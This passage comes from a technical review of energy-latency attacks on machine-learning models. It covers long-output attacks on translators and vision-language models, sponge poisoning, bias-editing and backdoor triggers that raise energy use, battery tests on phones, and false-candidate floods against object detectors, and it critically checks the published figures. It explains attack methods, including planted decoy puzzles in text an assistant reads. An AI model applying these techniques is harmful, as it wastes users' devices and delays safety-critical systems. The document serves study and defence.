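### Models that write one token at a time

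Translators, chatbots and captioning systems produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token takes another pass through the network, which uses the input and all the tokens written so far. The time for an answer is roughly

T ≈ T_in + N × t

where T_in is the time to read the input, N the number of output tokens and t the time per token. Writing stops at the end marker or at the operator's limit on N. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that the number of passes grows in direct proportion to the length of the output. (The time per token also creeps up as the text gets longer.)

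An early-exit network has a fixed number of layers, but the length of a text model's output has no natural maximum apart from the memory available for its text. If a typical translation has 20 tokens and the limit is 600, an attack can multiply the writing time by up to 30. With a limit of 100, the same attack on the same model can multiply it by at most 5. Gu and colleagues therefore advise treating the slowdown from an attack that reaches the limit as a result of the configuration as much as of the attack.

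Shumailov and colleagues slowed Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds with inputs of 50 characters, although Azure accepted up to 10,000. They evolved a pool of 500 inputs over 50 rounds, and the resulting translations ran to thousands of characters. An attacker can also increase the number of tokens in an input without making it longer. The 16 characters of "Athazagoraphobia" take four tokens, or seven with one typing error, while 16 characters that alternate letters and slashes take 16.

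Some slow inputs became fast later in the attack, and the researchers suspected that Azure was caching earlier translations. Caching might also explain the surprisingly low 1-millisecond baseline. On the researchers' own GPU, four other translators took between 0.05 and 0.25 seconds to translate ordinary sentences. Compared with those times, 6 seconds would be roughly 25 to 110 times as long, which is still a large increase but far less than 6,000 times.

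Later work on translation models confirmed the importance of the output limit. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack NMTSloth raised latency on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153% by changing a single character or token. Its developers checked 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most sentences need. On a mobile device, they found that translating the altered sentences used more than 30 times as much battery charge as translating normal ones.

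### Pictures that lengthen the answer

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. One part turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model writes the answer from these numbers and the question. Altering the picture therefore changes the probability of the end marker at every step, and an attacker who knows the model can compute alterations that keep this probability low.

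It is hard to predict how a pixel will affect an end marker many steps later, because each token depends on those before it. NICGSlowDown, an early attack on captioning systems, added a term to its objective that weakens this dependence, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain in their survey. It raised latency by up to 484%. Verbose Images extended the approach to large vision-language models. According to the survey, it made the answers of four models about eight times as long on average and raised latency by a factor of 2 to 24, depending on the model.

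Both attacks require access to the model's internals, but Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ChronoPatch* that an attack can work from the finished answers alone. They place small patches over at most 5% of a picture and use a genetic algorithm, like the Cambridge one, to find the patches that produce the longest replies. A further stage makes the patches fainter while keeping the reply long.

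On four open models, the patches raised latency by 48 to 293% and GPU energy by 41 to 250%. The replies also became more repetitive. The reply limit was 512 tokens for one model and 1,024 for the others. The researchers had switched off the usual controls on repetition, which might otherwise have cut some of these replies short.

They also attacked three commercial services, running versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with 500 queries each. Replies were 38 to 82% longer and took 1.8 to 2.3 times as long to arrive. On all three services, the wait grew at least as much as the text, so hidden reasoning or varying load on the services may have contributed to the delay.

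### What this means for phones and cars

A long answer drains a phone's battery only if the model runs on the phone. If the phone sends the picture to a server, the server does the extra work and the phone's owner mostly waits longer. Xing and colleagues ran their experiments on graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory and on commercial services, so their absolute energy figures do not apply to a phone. The percentages might still apply, since they depend mainly on how many tokens the model generates.

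The attacker also has to get the input onto the phone, and can do so through an assistant that summarises web pages or messages. Gu and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack that hides decoy puzzles in public text. A model that reads the text works on the puzzles before it answers. It uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers correctly, so the phone's owner would see a good answer that took a long time.

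A patch that the attacker has to compute separately for each picture is of little use against a car, because the camera delivers a new picture many times a second. VidDoS, an attack on models that interpret video, uses one fixed patch that works on many videos. The survey reports that it increased the number of tokens more than 205-fold and latency more than 15-fold. Latency probably rose much less because the model spends considerable time on the video before it writes anything. Xing and colleagues also cite an attack that uses text in a robot's view to trigger excessive reasoning. Such text would be much easier to set up beside a road than a precise pattern of pixels.

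Another attack specifically targets driving models. It tampers with the training data so that a certain kind of reflection in the camera image makes the model write an abnormally long answer. The researchers measured both the longer output and the resulting delay. The attacker needs access to the training data first, because a reflection has no such effect on an untampered model.

The maximum delay depends on the output limit. Suppose a driving model writes 50 tokens a second and normally needs 40 for a decision, which takes 0.8 seconds. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an attack could stretch this to over 20 seconds. With a limit of 60, it could add only 0.4 seconds, though the car might then get an unfinished decision. A car maker can set a limit this low because driving decisions have a predictable length. A phone assistant needs a higher limit because it also has to write long letters and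 summaries, and this leaves more room for an attack.

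## Draining the battery of a phone or sensor

The oldest attacks on batteries keep a device awake. In 1999 Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson pointed out that a small wireless device has to spend most of its time asleep to make its battery last, and that an attacker who keeps contacting it can keep it awake until the battery is flat. They called this "sleep deprivation torture". In 2004 Thomas Martin and colleagues described three ways to drain a mobile computer's battery: sending it repeated requests, getting it to run a legitimate but energy-hungry task, and altering its software so that ordinary tasks use more energy.

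Sponge examples resemble Martin's second method. However, a crafted picture raises an image classifier's energy use by only a few per cent, and the attacker has to keep sending such pictures. Altering the model, which resembles Martin's third method, can raise energy use by more, and the increase applies to every picture the owner takes.

### Training a model to use more energy

Sponge poisoning takes place during training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to reduce its loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* adds a second term, so that training minimises

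Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

The first sum runs over all training examples x with their labels y, and the second over the examples the attacker controls. E is the smooth count of non-zero activations described earlier, and λ sets how strongly E affects training. Because of the minus sign, training favours weights that give correct answers and leave few zeros for a chip to skip. If λ is too large, accuracy falls.

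The attacker has to compute some of the updates to the weights, because the second term is part of the training procedure. Adding doctored pictures to the training set is not enough. A company that trains models for others could compute these updates, as could a participant in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each contributes updates. Controlling 5% of the updates worked about as well as controlling 15%.

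The researchers poisoned two classifiers on three sets of pictures and estimated the energy use with the Cambridge simulator. The table gives their results for the larger values of λ when the attacker controlled 15% of the updates. "Share of full energy" is the energy a zero-skipping chip would use, divided by the energy of a chip that skips nothing.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Share of full energy, clean → poisoned | Energy factor |
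|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 75% → 92% | 1.23 |
| Small objects (CIFAR-10) | VGG-16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 69% → 89% | 1.30 |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 77% → 97% | 1.26 |
| Road signs | VGG-16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 71% → 96% | 1.35 |
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 67% → 98% | 1.46 |
| Faces | VGG-16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 63% → 98% | 1.57 |

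The factor of 1.57 is close to the maximum for that network. A clean VGG-16 uses 62.7% of the full energy on faces, so an attack on its zeros could increase its energy use by a factor of at most 1/0.627, or 1.59. The factor is smaller for the other networks partly because their clean versions saved less energy from zeros.

A customer who checks only accuracy would accept most of these models, and the two face classifiers even became more accurate. An energy limit in the contract would give limited protection, because the attacker can lower λ until the model just meets the limit. The customer does not know what share a clean model would have used, which ranges from 63 to 77% in the table.

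Rounding could weaken the attack on a real phone. For the face classifiers, the researchers set the constant σ in E to 0.000001, so an activation of 0.01 already scores 0.99, almost as much as an activation of 10. Poisoned networks can therefore meet the objective with very small activations. Phones often run networks with 8-bit numbers. If these cover the range from 0 to 6, they are 0.024 apart, so 0.01 rounds to zero and the chip could skip it. The simulator counts energy for every non-zero value, however small, so its factors may be too high for such a phone.

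### Editing a finished model

SkipSponge, by te Lintelo and colleagues, changes only the biases of a trained model, so the attacker needs no control over training. A higher bias makes more of a neuron's sums positive, so the ReLU that follows outputs fewer zeros.

In the small edge-detecting layer from earlier, the second neuron computes ReLU(b − a + 1). For the contrasting strip (9, 2, 6), the sum is −6, so the output is zero and the chip can skip it. Raising the bias from 1 to 8 makes the output 1, which the chip can't skip. The same change raises the neuron's output for the flat grey strip from 1 to 8, which may cause errors in later layers. The attacker has to find biases that can be raised without making the model's answers wrong.

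The attack works by trial and error. The attacker runs a small sample of data, at most 1% of the training set, through the model and records the mean and standard deviation of the sums that each bias affects. He starts with the earliest layers because they have the most activations in these models and a change to an early layer alters everything after it. Within a layer, he starts with the bias whose sums are most negative, since it produces the most zeros. He raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations, then measures accuracy and simulated energy again. If accuracy has dropped too far or the energy has gone down, he undoes the last step and moves on to the next bias. Otherwise he raises the same bias further.

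SkipSponge raised simulated energy use by up to 13%, much less than the best results of sponge poisoning, but the attacker needs far less access. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could download a popular model, edit it and upload it again, or that an employee could edit a company's model directly. They also attacked networks that generate pictures, and participants in a user study judged the pictures from SkipSponge closer to the originals than those from sponge poisoning in 87% of cases, so SkipSponge's effects might be harder to notice.

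### Models that use more energy only on a trigger

A model that uses more energy on every picture might fail a test of its energy use. A backdoor is meant to avoid this by staying inactive until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) used a faint ramp of brightness across the whole picture as the trigger. They first trained the network to put pictures with the ramp in a separate class, so that it learned to tell them apart. They then removed this class and trained the network to label pictures with the ramp correctly. In both stages, the objective rewarded non-zero activations on pictures with the trigger and penalised them on the rest.

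Across two networks and two sets of pictures, the trigger raised simulated energy use by only 1.1 to 1.4% over what the same model used on clean pictures, and by 0.8 to 3.1% over what an untampered model used. Three of the four backdoored models also used more energy than the untampered model on clean pictures, so the attack did not stay hidden in the way its designers wanted. For MobileNet-V2 on the harder set of pictures, accuracy was 61% on triggered inputs, compared with 73% for the untampered model on clean ones.

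In their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two aims. The same weights have to produce many zeros on clean inputs and few on triggered ones, and a small network may not have the capacity for both. An attacker also has to get the trigger into the owner's pictures repeatedly. When the goal is to drain a battery, this kind of backdoor loses most of the benefit of tampering with the model.

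### Measurements on two phones

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested sponge poisoning on two real phones. One had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest processor, and a 4,600 milliamp-hour (mAh) battery. The other had the older Snapdragon 845. The researchers trained MobileNetV2 and its successor MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10. In the poisoned versions, the attacker controlled 25% of the training data. The researchers tried three attack strengths on MobileNetV3 (λ = 1, 10 and 20) and one on MobileNetV2 (λ = 10).

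An Android app classified test pictures continuously for about 25 to 40 minutes. Before each run, the researchers fully charged the battery, switched on flight mode, closed all other apps and set the screen to its lowest brightness. The amount of work in a run is not entirely clear, because the paper describes the baseline as 100,000 pictures but also as 100 passes over 10,000 pictures, which would be a million. The baseline's battery use is 15% in the text and 16% in the table.

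During the first ten passes with the clean MobileNetV3, the newer phone drew an average of 9.3 watts. It then overheated and slowed down, and the average fell to 6.3 watts. The researchers therefore recorded the first ten passes separately.

The table shows how much charge each run used, according to the phone's battery indicator. The next two columns give the changes in running time and average power that the test app logged after the first ten passes. The last column gives the change in energy, calculated from those two columns by multiplying power by time.

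| Phone chip and model | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Time | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 16% → 17% | −9.1% | +10.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 16% → 20% | −13.3% | +10.3% | −4.3% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 16% → 21% | −8.8% | +11.9% | +2.1% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 16% → 20% | +0.4% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| 845, MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 16% → 18% | −0.3% | +0.9% | +0.6% |
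| 845, MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 16% → 19% | −0.3% | +1.2% | +0.9% |
| 845, MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 16% → 18% | −1.8% | +1.5% | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 14% → 16% | +4.5% | −3.4% | +0.9% |

The poisoned models used 6 to 31% more charge according to the battery indicator, but their energy use calculated from power and time ranged from 4% lower to 2% higher. These results cannot both be right, and the paper does not reconcile them.

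The indicator moves in steps of one percentage point, so rounding could explain a change from 16 to 17 but not one from 16 to 21. However, its readings differ from the app's log even without tampering. At the logged current, the clean MobileNetV3 run should have used about 1,040 mAh, or 23% of the battery, but the indicator showed 16%. Indicators can stay near 100% for a while after a full charge, which might explain part of the gap.

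Google's Battery Historian, a tool for analysing battery logs, gave a third result. It estimated that the newer phone discharged at 36% an hour with the clean MobileNetV2 and 45% an hour with the poisoned one, whereas in the app's log, power fell slightly between those two runs. Battery Historian reports the rate only in steps (36, 40, 45 and 52% an hour on the newer phone), so small differences can look large.

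The running times suggest another possible cause. A poisoned network should take at least as long as a clean one, yet on the newer phone the poisoned MobileNetV3 finished 9 to 13% sooner while drawing 10 to 12% more power. A phone that started cooler, or was in a cooler room, would show this pattern because it would slow down less. The tables give one value per setting, without error bars, so readers cannot tell how much two runs of the same model would have differed.

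Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works on the newer chip. They put the extra consumption for MobileNetV2 at 20%, though going from 16 to 20% is an increase of 25%. They say they cannot draw a firm conclusion for the older chip, and suggest that it lacks the accelerators the attack exploits. This is plausible, but they did not show that the newer chip skips zero activations. Their example of a phone chip that skips zeros is the Samsung Exynos 9820, which they did not test, and its figures are for zero weights, not zero activations.

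So the experiment leaves open whether sponge poisoning drains a phone measurably faster. Better methods exist. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, a study of language models on a phone, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) describes an app that logs voltage and current every 100 milliseconds. Its researchers subtract the power of the idle phone and add up the rest over time:

E = ∫ (P(t) − P_idle) dt

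They preferred this to an external power meter, which is more precise but bypasses the battery and so changes how the phone heats up. To measure sponge poisoning, one would also want many runs, alternating between the clean and the poisoned model and all starting at the same temperature.

### The figure of 14 to 21%

A later review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the attack increased battery consumption and that "the battery consumption ranges from 14 to 21%". A reader could easily mistake this range for the extra drain caused by the attack, which makes the phone results look firmer than they are.

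In the original tables, the figures of 14% and 21% are the battery charge used in a whole run. The 21% comes from the poisoned MobileNetV3 on the newer phone, and the 14% comes from the clean MobileNetV2 on the older phone. The range therefore covers both clean and poisoned models, and shows how much charge about half an hour of non-stop classification uses.

The same review's summary table lists "25% battery drain" for the attack. This matches the rise from 16 to 20% for MobileNetV2 on the newer phone, so it is a relative increase in the indicator's reading. The original tables show no run that drained a quarter of the battery. Of the 17 attack papers the review covers, this is the only one on availability, so the review's evidence on the risk to batteries comes from this one experiment.

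### Wearables and small sensors

A sensor that does little except run a small network all day should be more exposed to these attacks than a phone. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that recognise activities such as walking from a device's motion sensors. The study used two public datasets of smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and applied the sponge objective to 10% or 100% of the training data.

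They report that energy use and delay both rose with the share of poisoned data, but the differences in their graphs could easily be noise. They ran the networks on a Windows desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti Super graphics card, and estimated the energy with a software package called CodeCarbon. Networks this small use very little of such a machine's capacity, and some of the readings were at or near zero, which they attribute to the tool's limited precision. Ordinary GPU code also does not skip zeros, as Gu and colleagues note.

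The attack was also not well hidden, because accuracy dropped noticeably with 10% of the data poisoned and recovered only when the attacker controlled all of it. Hasan and colleagues also found that pruning, which removes less important weights or neurons, lowered energy use in both poisoned and clean models. The study's abstract mentions faster battery drain, but the experiments did not involve a battery. The results are a reason to test real wearables, though they give little idea of what such a test would find.

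The spiking networks described earlier suit always-on sensors better, and the estimated effect of an attack on them is clearer. The attack can also require very little tampering. Raptis and Stratigopoulos built a fixed mask for spoken digits that adds or removes spikes at only 304 positions. Their mask for hand gestures changes 30,465 positions and has a smaller effect.

### From the model's energy to battery life

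A network that uses 57% more energy shortens battery life by less than 57%, because the rest of the device draws power too. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the screen, radios and processor use most of a phone's power. The network accounts for only part of the processor's share.

Suppose the device draws an average power P, of which the network accounts for a share s, and an attack multiplies the network's power by A. The network then draws s × A × P and everything else still draws (1 − s) × P, so the new total is

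P′ = P × (1 + s(A − 1))

and a battery that used to last T hours lasts T / (1 + s(A − 1)).

A phone with a 15 watt-hour battery and an average draw of 1.5 watts lasts ten hours. If the neural network accounts for 20% of that power, SkipSponge's best result (A = 1.13) raises the total by 2.6% and shortens battery life to 9.7 hours. Sponge poisoning's best result (A = 1.57) raises the total by 11.4% and shortens battery life to 9.0 hours. The table shows other cases for a device that normally lasts ten hours, including a factor of 1.03, about what the best crafted pictures achieved in the Cambridge simulator.

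| Network's share of power | A = 1.03 | A = 1.13 | A = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 h 59 min | 9 h 56 min | 9 h 43 min |
| 20% | 9 h 56 min | 9 h 45 min | 8 h 59 min |
| 80% | 9 h 46 min | 9 h 03 min | 6 h 52 min |

The shares are assumptions. An owner who uses the camera's AI features a few times a day would probably be below 5%, and reaching 20% would take heavy use. The bottom row is closer to a dedicated sensor, and there a factor of 1.57 would shorten battery life by almost a third. That could matter a great deal if the battery is hard to reach, for example on a pylon.

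An attack halves battery life when s(A − 1) equals 1. If the share s is 20%, the factor A must be 6. Attacks on zeros cannot reach that factor unless the clean network skips more than five sixths of its work, which none of the networks in the tables above does. Long outputs from a language model can exceed it because they keep the processor busy for many times as long.

### Getting the attack onto the phone

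Sending pictures by message is a poor way to deliver an attack on zeros. In the Cambridge simulator, the best crafted pictures each made MobileNet-V2 use only about 2.5 millijoules more than ordinary photographs did. An attacker would have to send about 220,000 of them for this added energy to use up one per cent of a 15 watt-hour battery, or 540 joules. The classifier's ordinary work on about 6,300 pictures, crafted or not, would use as much. Receiving the pictures by radio would also take energy.

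Text is more promising for an attacker where the phone itself runs a language model. Suppose a message makes an assistant write for an extra minute while the phone draws 6.3 watts, as the newer phone in the experiment did. That uses 378 joules, or 0.7% of the battery's charge, so about 140 such messages would empty it. This works only if the assistant processes each message without waiting for the owner to ask, and if the maker's output limit allows that much text. A web page could carry the same text, but it would usually affect the phone only when the owner asks for a summary.

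Patterns placed in front of a camera have the same limits as crafted pictures, and they are also hard to use against a phone because it spends most of its day in a pocket. A fixed camera or gesture sensor is more exposed, because an attacker may be able to leave something in its view for weeks.

An attacker who poisons a model doesn't need to send anything to the device. An app's developer might download the model from a public collection or buy it from a company that trains models, check its accuracy and ship it to every user. This seems the most plausible route for attacks on zeros, but the damage depends on how long the model runs. Android and iOS both restrict what most apps can do when they are off the screen, so a poisoned photo filter uses extra energy mainly while somebody is using it. If the filter's network normally draws 2 watts for one hour a day, an attack that multiplies its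 energy use by 1.13 wastes 0.26 watt-hours a day, or 1.7% of a full charge. An attack that multiplies it by 1.57 wastes 1.14 watt-hours, or 7.6%.

The developer's users will also have many different phones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile devices, lists this variety as an open problem for energy attacks. A model that uses more energy on a chip with zero-skipping hardware may use no extra energy on another user's phone.

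Overheating protection further limits the drain. Once it starts, a poisoned model takes longer to process each picture instead of drawing more and more power. The owner may notice that the phone is slow and warm well before the battery runs out.

### Why an attacker with an app would bother

Someone who can get a malicious app onto a phone has simpler ways to drain it. The app can run an untampered network, or any other heavy calculation, in a loop for as long as the system allows. The newer phone drew 6.3 watts with the clean MobileNetV3, which would drain a 15 watt-hour battery in about 2.4 hours instead of ten. The most strongly poisoned version drew 7.1 watts, which would drain it in about 2.1 hours. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from keeping the processor busy, as in the sleep deprivation attacks of 1999. An app with the right permissions could also keep the screen, satellite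 positioning or radio on.

A sponge attack makes more sense for somebody who cannot install an app on the phone, such as a supplier of models, or who needs to avoid blame. The developer's app works as claimed and contains no malicious code. The extra energy use comes from numbers in a model file that hardly anyone can interpret, so the phone's owner may conclude that the app just uses a lot of battery.

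The way Android estimates each app's battery use could help hide the drain from a poisoned network. According to Wang and colleagues, Android bases the estimate on how long the app uses each component. If the processor uses 100 mAh in 20 minutes and an app occupies it for 10 of those minutes, Android attributes 50 mAh to that app. If a poisoned network makes the app draw more power in the same 10 minutes, the processor's total rises, and Android attributes part of the increase to whatever ran in the other 10.

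Someone might also tamper with the model inside an existing app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study that extracted about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. They also describe an attack called DeepPayload, which inserted malicious behaviour into the compiled models of 54 out of 116 apps without any retraining. An attacker could edit the biases in the same way and offer the altered app on an unofficial app store. But the attacker could also add a draining loop to the app, or something more profitable, such as code that steals passwords. The plausible attacker is therefore someone who can change only the model and who gains from a product's poor battery life, such as a supplier working for a competitor.

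## Flooding an object detector with false candidates

An object detector has to find every vehicle, pedestrian and sign in a picture, and the number of objects isn't known in advance. Most detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects and then remove the surplus. Removing it takes longer when more of the boxes seem to contain objects, so an attacker can slow a detector down by filling the picture with false objects.

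The network that proposes the boxes is harder to attack. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried the Cambridge sponge attack on the network inside YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. The attack failed because the great majority of activations were already non-zero on most pictures. The team then attacked the step that removes surplus boxes.

### From a picture to a list of objects

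YOLOv5, the version that most of the attacks below target, works in five steps:

1. It rescales the picture, typically to 640 by 640 pixels.
2. The network divides the picture into grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and proposes three boxes for each cell. This gives 3 × (6,400 + 1,600 + 400) = 25,200 candidate boxes, whatever the picture shows. Each has an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object, and a score for every class, such as car or pedestrian.
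3. A filter multiplies each candidate's objectness by its highest class score to get its confidence, and discards the candidate unless this exceeds a threshold, by default 0.25.
4. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes boxes that duplicate a more confident one.
5. The detector passes on the remaining boxes, in a car usually to a tracker that follows each object from frame to frame.

According to *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), these detectors produce duplicate detections of the same object because training usually matches several boxes to each object.

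The network performs the same operations on every picture, but NMS processes only the candidates that pass the filter. On ordinary driving pictures, about 100 of the 25,200 candidates pass. The attacker tries to get thousands more through.

### How NMS compares boxes

NMS measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. That is above YOLOv5's default limit of 0.45, so NMS would treat them as the same object.

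The basic algorithm sorts the candidate boxes by confidence. It keeps the most confident box, compares it with all the others and discards those whose IoU with it exceeds the limit. It repeats this with the most confident of the remaining boxes until none are left.

Suppose three candidates surround a car and two surround a pedestrian some distance away. NMS keeps the best car box after four comparisons and discards the other two car boxes. It then compares the two pedestrian boxes and discards the weaker one. That makes five comparisons. If the five boxes had been far apart, NMS would have discarded none of them and made 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. For n boxes, the maximum is

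(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

so doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work. (Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, which would be vastly larger, but the comparisons in successive rounds add up and do not multiply.)

The simplest version of NMS handles each class separately so that a car box doesn't remove a pedestrian box. An attacker does best against this version by giving all the false boxes the same class. A faster version shifts the coordinates of each class's boxes so that those of different classes can't overlap, then processes them all together.

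### Why the delay grows much less than the number of comparisons

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) presented an attack called Groundswell. Its most aggressive pattern raised the number of candidates entering NMS on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible comparisons rose roughly 36,000-fold, from 5,050 to about 180 million. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card, NMS took 30.7 milliseconds instead of 1.7, and the whole detector took 41.4 milliseconds instead of 15.2, only 2.7 times as long.

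Most of the gap arises because graphics processors make thousands of comparisons at once but take a fixed amount of time to start any job. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this startup time dominates when there are few candidates, and that the total time grows with the square of their number only beyond a certain point. The Groundswell figures fit this. If 180 million comparisons take 30.7 milliseconds, 5,050 at the same rate would take less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Nearly all of the original 1.7 milliseconds was therefore startup time, and the attack could add many comparisons before they made a noticeable difference.

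The other reason is that NMS accounts for only a small part of the detector's normal running time. The remaining 13.5 milliseconds went on the network and other steps that the attack does not prolong. (Adding these to the 30.7 for NMS gives 44.2 milliseconds, slightly more than the measured total of 41.4, so the timings are probably uncertain by a few milliseconds.)

The delay also has a maximum, because YOLOv5 produces at most 25,200 candidates at this picture size. If all of them passed the filter, NMS would have about 318 million possible comparisons. At the rate above, the detector would take roughly 68 milliseconds, or 4.4 times as long as normal.

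### Phantom Sponges

Phantom Sponges was the first attack on the availability of a complete detector, according to Shapira and colleagues. It adds the same universal perturbation to every frame. The search adjusts the pattern's pixels, within a limit on the total change, to minimise

λ₁ × L_objects + λ₂ × L_area + λ₃ × L_real

L_objects adds up how far each rejected candidate falls short of the confidence threshold. Reducing it pushes more candidates over the threshold. Candidates that pass no longer contribute, so the search concentrates on the rest. L_area is the average area of the boxes that pass. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS discards fewer of them in each round and needs more rounds. They also leave room for more false boxes.

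L_real preserves the real detections, because the operator might notice the attack sooner if they disappeared. For each object that the detector found in the clean picture, L_real adds one minus the IoU between that object's box and the best-matching box in the altered picture. Preserving real detections conflicts with producing as many false boxes as possible, and the weights λ₁ and λ₃ set the balance.

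Shapira and colleagues computed the pattern from 1,500 driving pictures and tested it on 500 others. With all the weight on false boxes, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. Giving some weight to L_real reduced the number of candidates to 13,800 and raised that share to 56%. The false objects then appeared mostly at the sides of the picture, where there are usually few real ones. Random noise of the same strength did not work, and slightly reduced the time NMS took.

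The tests ran on a laptop with an Nvidia Quadro T1000 graphics chip and an Intel Core i7 processor. In the main result, processing took 45% longer and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate test on video, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second, so each frame took about two and a half times as long.

### Overload

Chen and colleagues asked whether the attacker needs to worry about overlap at all. They timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes, including one extreme in which it could discard none and another in which all the boxes were identical. For the same number of candidates, the two extremes differed by a factor of only about two. Increasing the number of candidates raised the time up to 20-fold. They summarise this as

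T = s × (n² + b × n)

where n is the number of candidates, b the number of boxes that survive NMS and s a constant for the hardware. If every box survives, b equals n and the time is 2sn². If only one survives, it is close to sn². Overlap matters so little because common software for graphics processors calculates the IoU of every pair before it discards anything, including pairs that the step-by-step algorithm would never reach.

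Overload therefore drops the terms for area and overlap and only tries to raise the candidates' confidence. The search is then faster and needs less memory, because it no longer has to track every pair of boxes. To fill the picture evenly, the attack divides the picture into a grid and puts less effort into cells that already contain many objects or in which it cannot create more.

The tests used YOLOv5s on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, with 1,000 everyday photographs. An ordinary picture took 16.4 milliseconds and an attacked one roughly 213 milliseconds, about 13 times as long. For more than 90% of the pictures, over 20,000 candidates entered NMS. The RTX 3090 in the Groundswell tests handled nearly as many candidates in a fraction of the time. Judging by the two sets of figures, the RTX 3090 made comparisons roughly four to six times as fast, although some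 of this may be due to differences in software.

Overload computes a separate change for each picture and needs full knowledge of the detector. Chen and colleagues concede that this seems impractical in the real world and present the attack as a reason to design more robust models. The attack shows how badly a small computer can handle a very large number of candidates, but not how an attacker would get the altered pictures into a car.

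### How much delay an attacker gives up to keep real detections

Groundswell uses a simpler method than Phantom Sponges to preserve real detections. In pictures from a car's camera, most objects lie near the horizon. In a sample of 2,000 such pictures, the middle 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects. Groundswell therefore adds its pattern only above and below a horizontal band across the middle. During the search, it widens or narrows the band until the band covers the share of objects that the attacker wants to preserve.

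The table gives results on the RTX 3090 for three versions of YOLO. The aggressive pattern has no target for preserving objects, while the cautious pattern has a target of leaving 80% of them inside the band.

| Detector | Pattern | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Real detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | none | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
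| YOLOv5s | cautious | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| YOLOv8s | none | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s | aggressive | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21% |
| YOLOv8s | cautious | 4,400 | 3.7 ms | 14.2 ms | 70% |
| YOLOv11s | none | 50 | 1.6 ms | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | aggressive | 7,500 | 6.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 9% |
| YOLOv11s | cautious | 6,200 | 4.8 ms | 18.7 ms | 50% |

On YOLOv5s, the cautious pattern produces about a third fewer false candidates but adds about two thirds less delay, because the work grows with the square of the number of candidates. It is also not very stealthy, since the detector still misses 36% of the objects it would otherwise have found and reports many that do not exist. Missing a third of the vehicles on a road could well be more dangerous than a 9-millisecond delay.

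The newer detectors slow down much less. YOLOv8 proposes one box per grid cell instead of three, so it has only 8,400 candidates and makes at most a ninth as many comparisons. The cautious pattern slowed YOLOv8s by 1.4 milliseconds.

Xia and colleagues compare the delays with a limit of 30 milliseconds, which they take from an industry article on highly automated driving. On the RTX 3090, only YOLOv5s exceeded this limit, and it did not do so with the cautious pattern. Gu and colleagues add that no single limit exists, because the acceptable delay depends on a car's speed, sensors and braking distance. They also point out a discrepancy in the Groundswell paper, where the text gives a more than 300-fold rise in candidates and a rise of about 250% in running time on YOLOv5s, but the table gives 188-fold and 172%.

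Phantom Sponges did about as well in the same tests. One of its settings kept 63% of the real detections on YOLOv5s and took 24.9 milliseconds. Groundswell's main advantage is that each round of the search takes about 50 seconds instead of 250. This saves about five and a half hours over 100 rounds, but the attacker needs to run the search only once.

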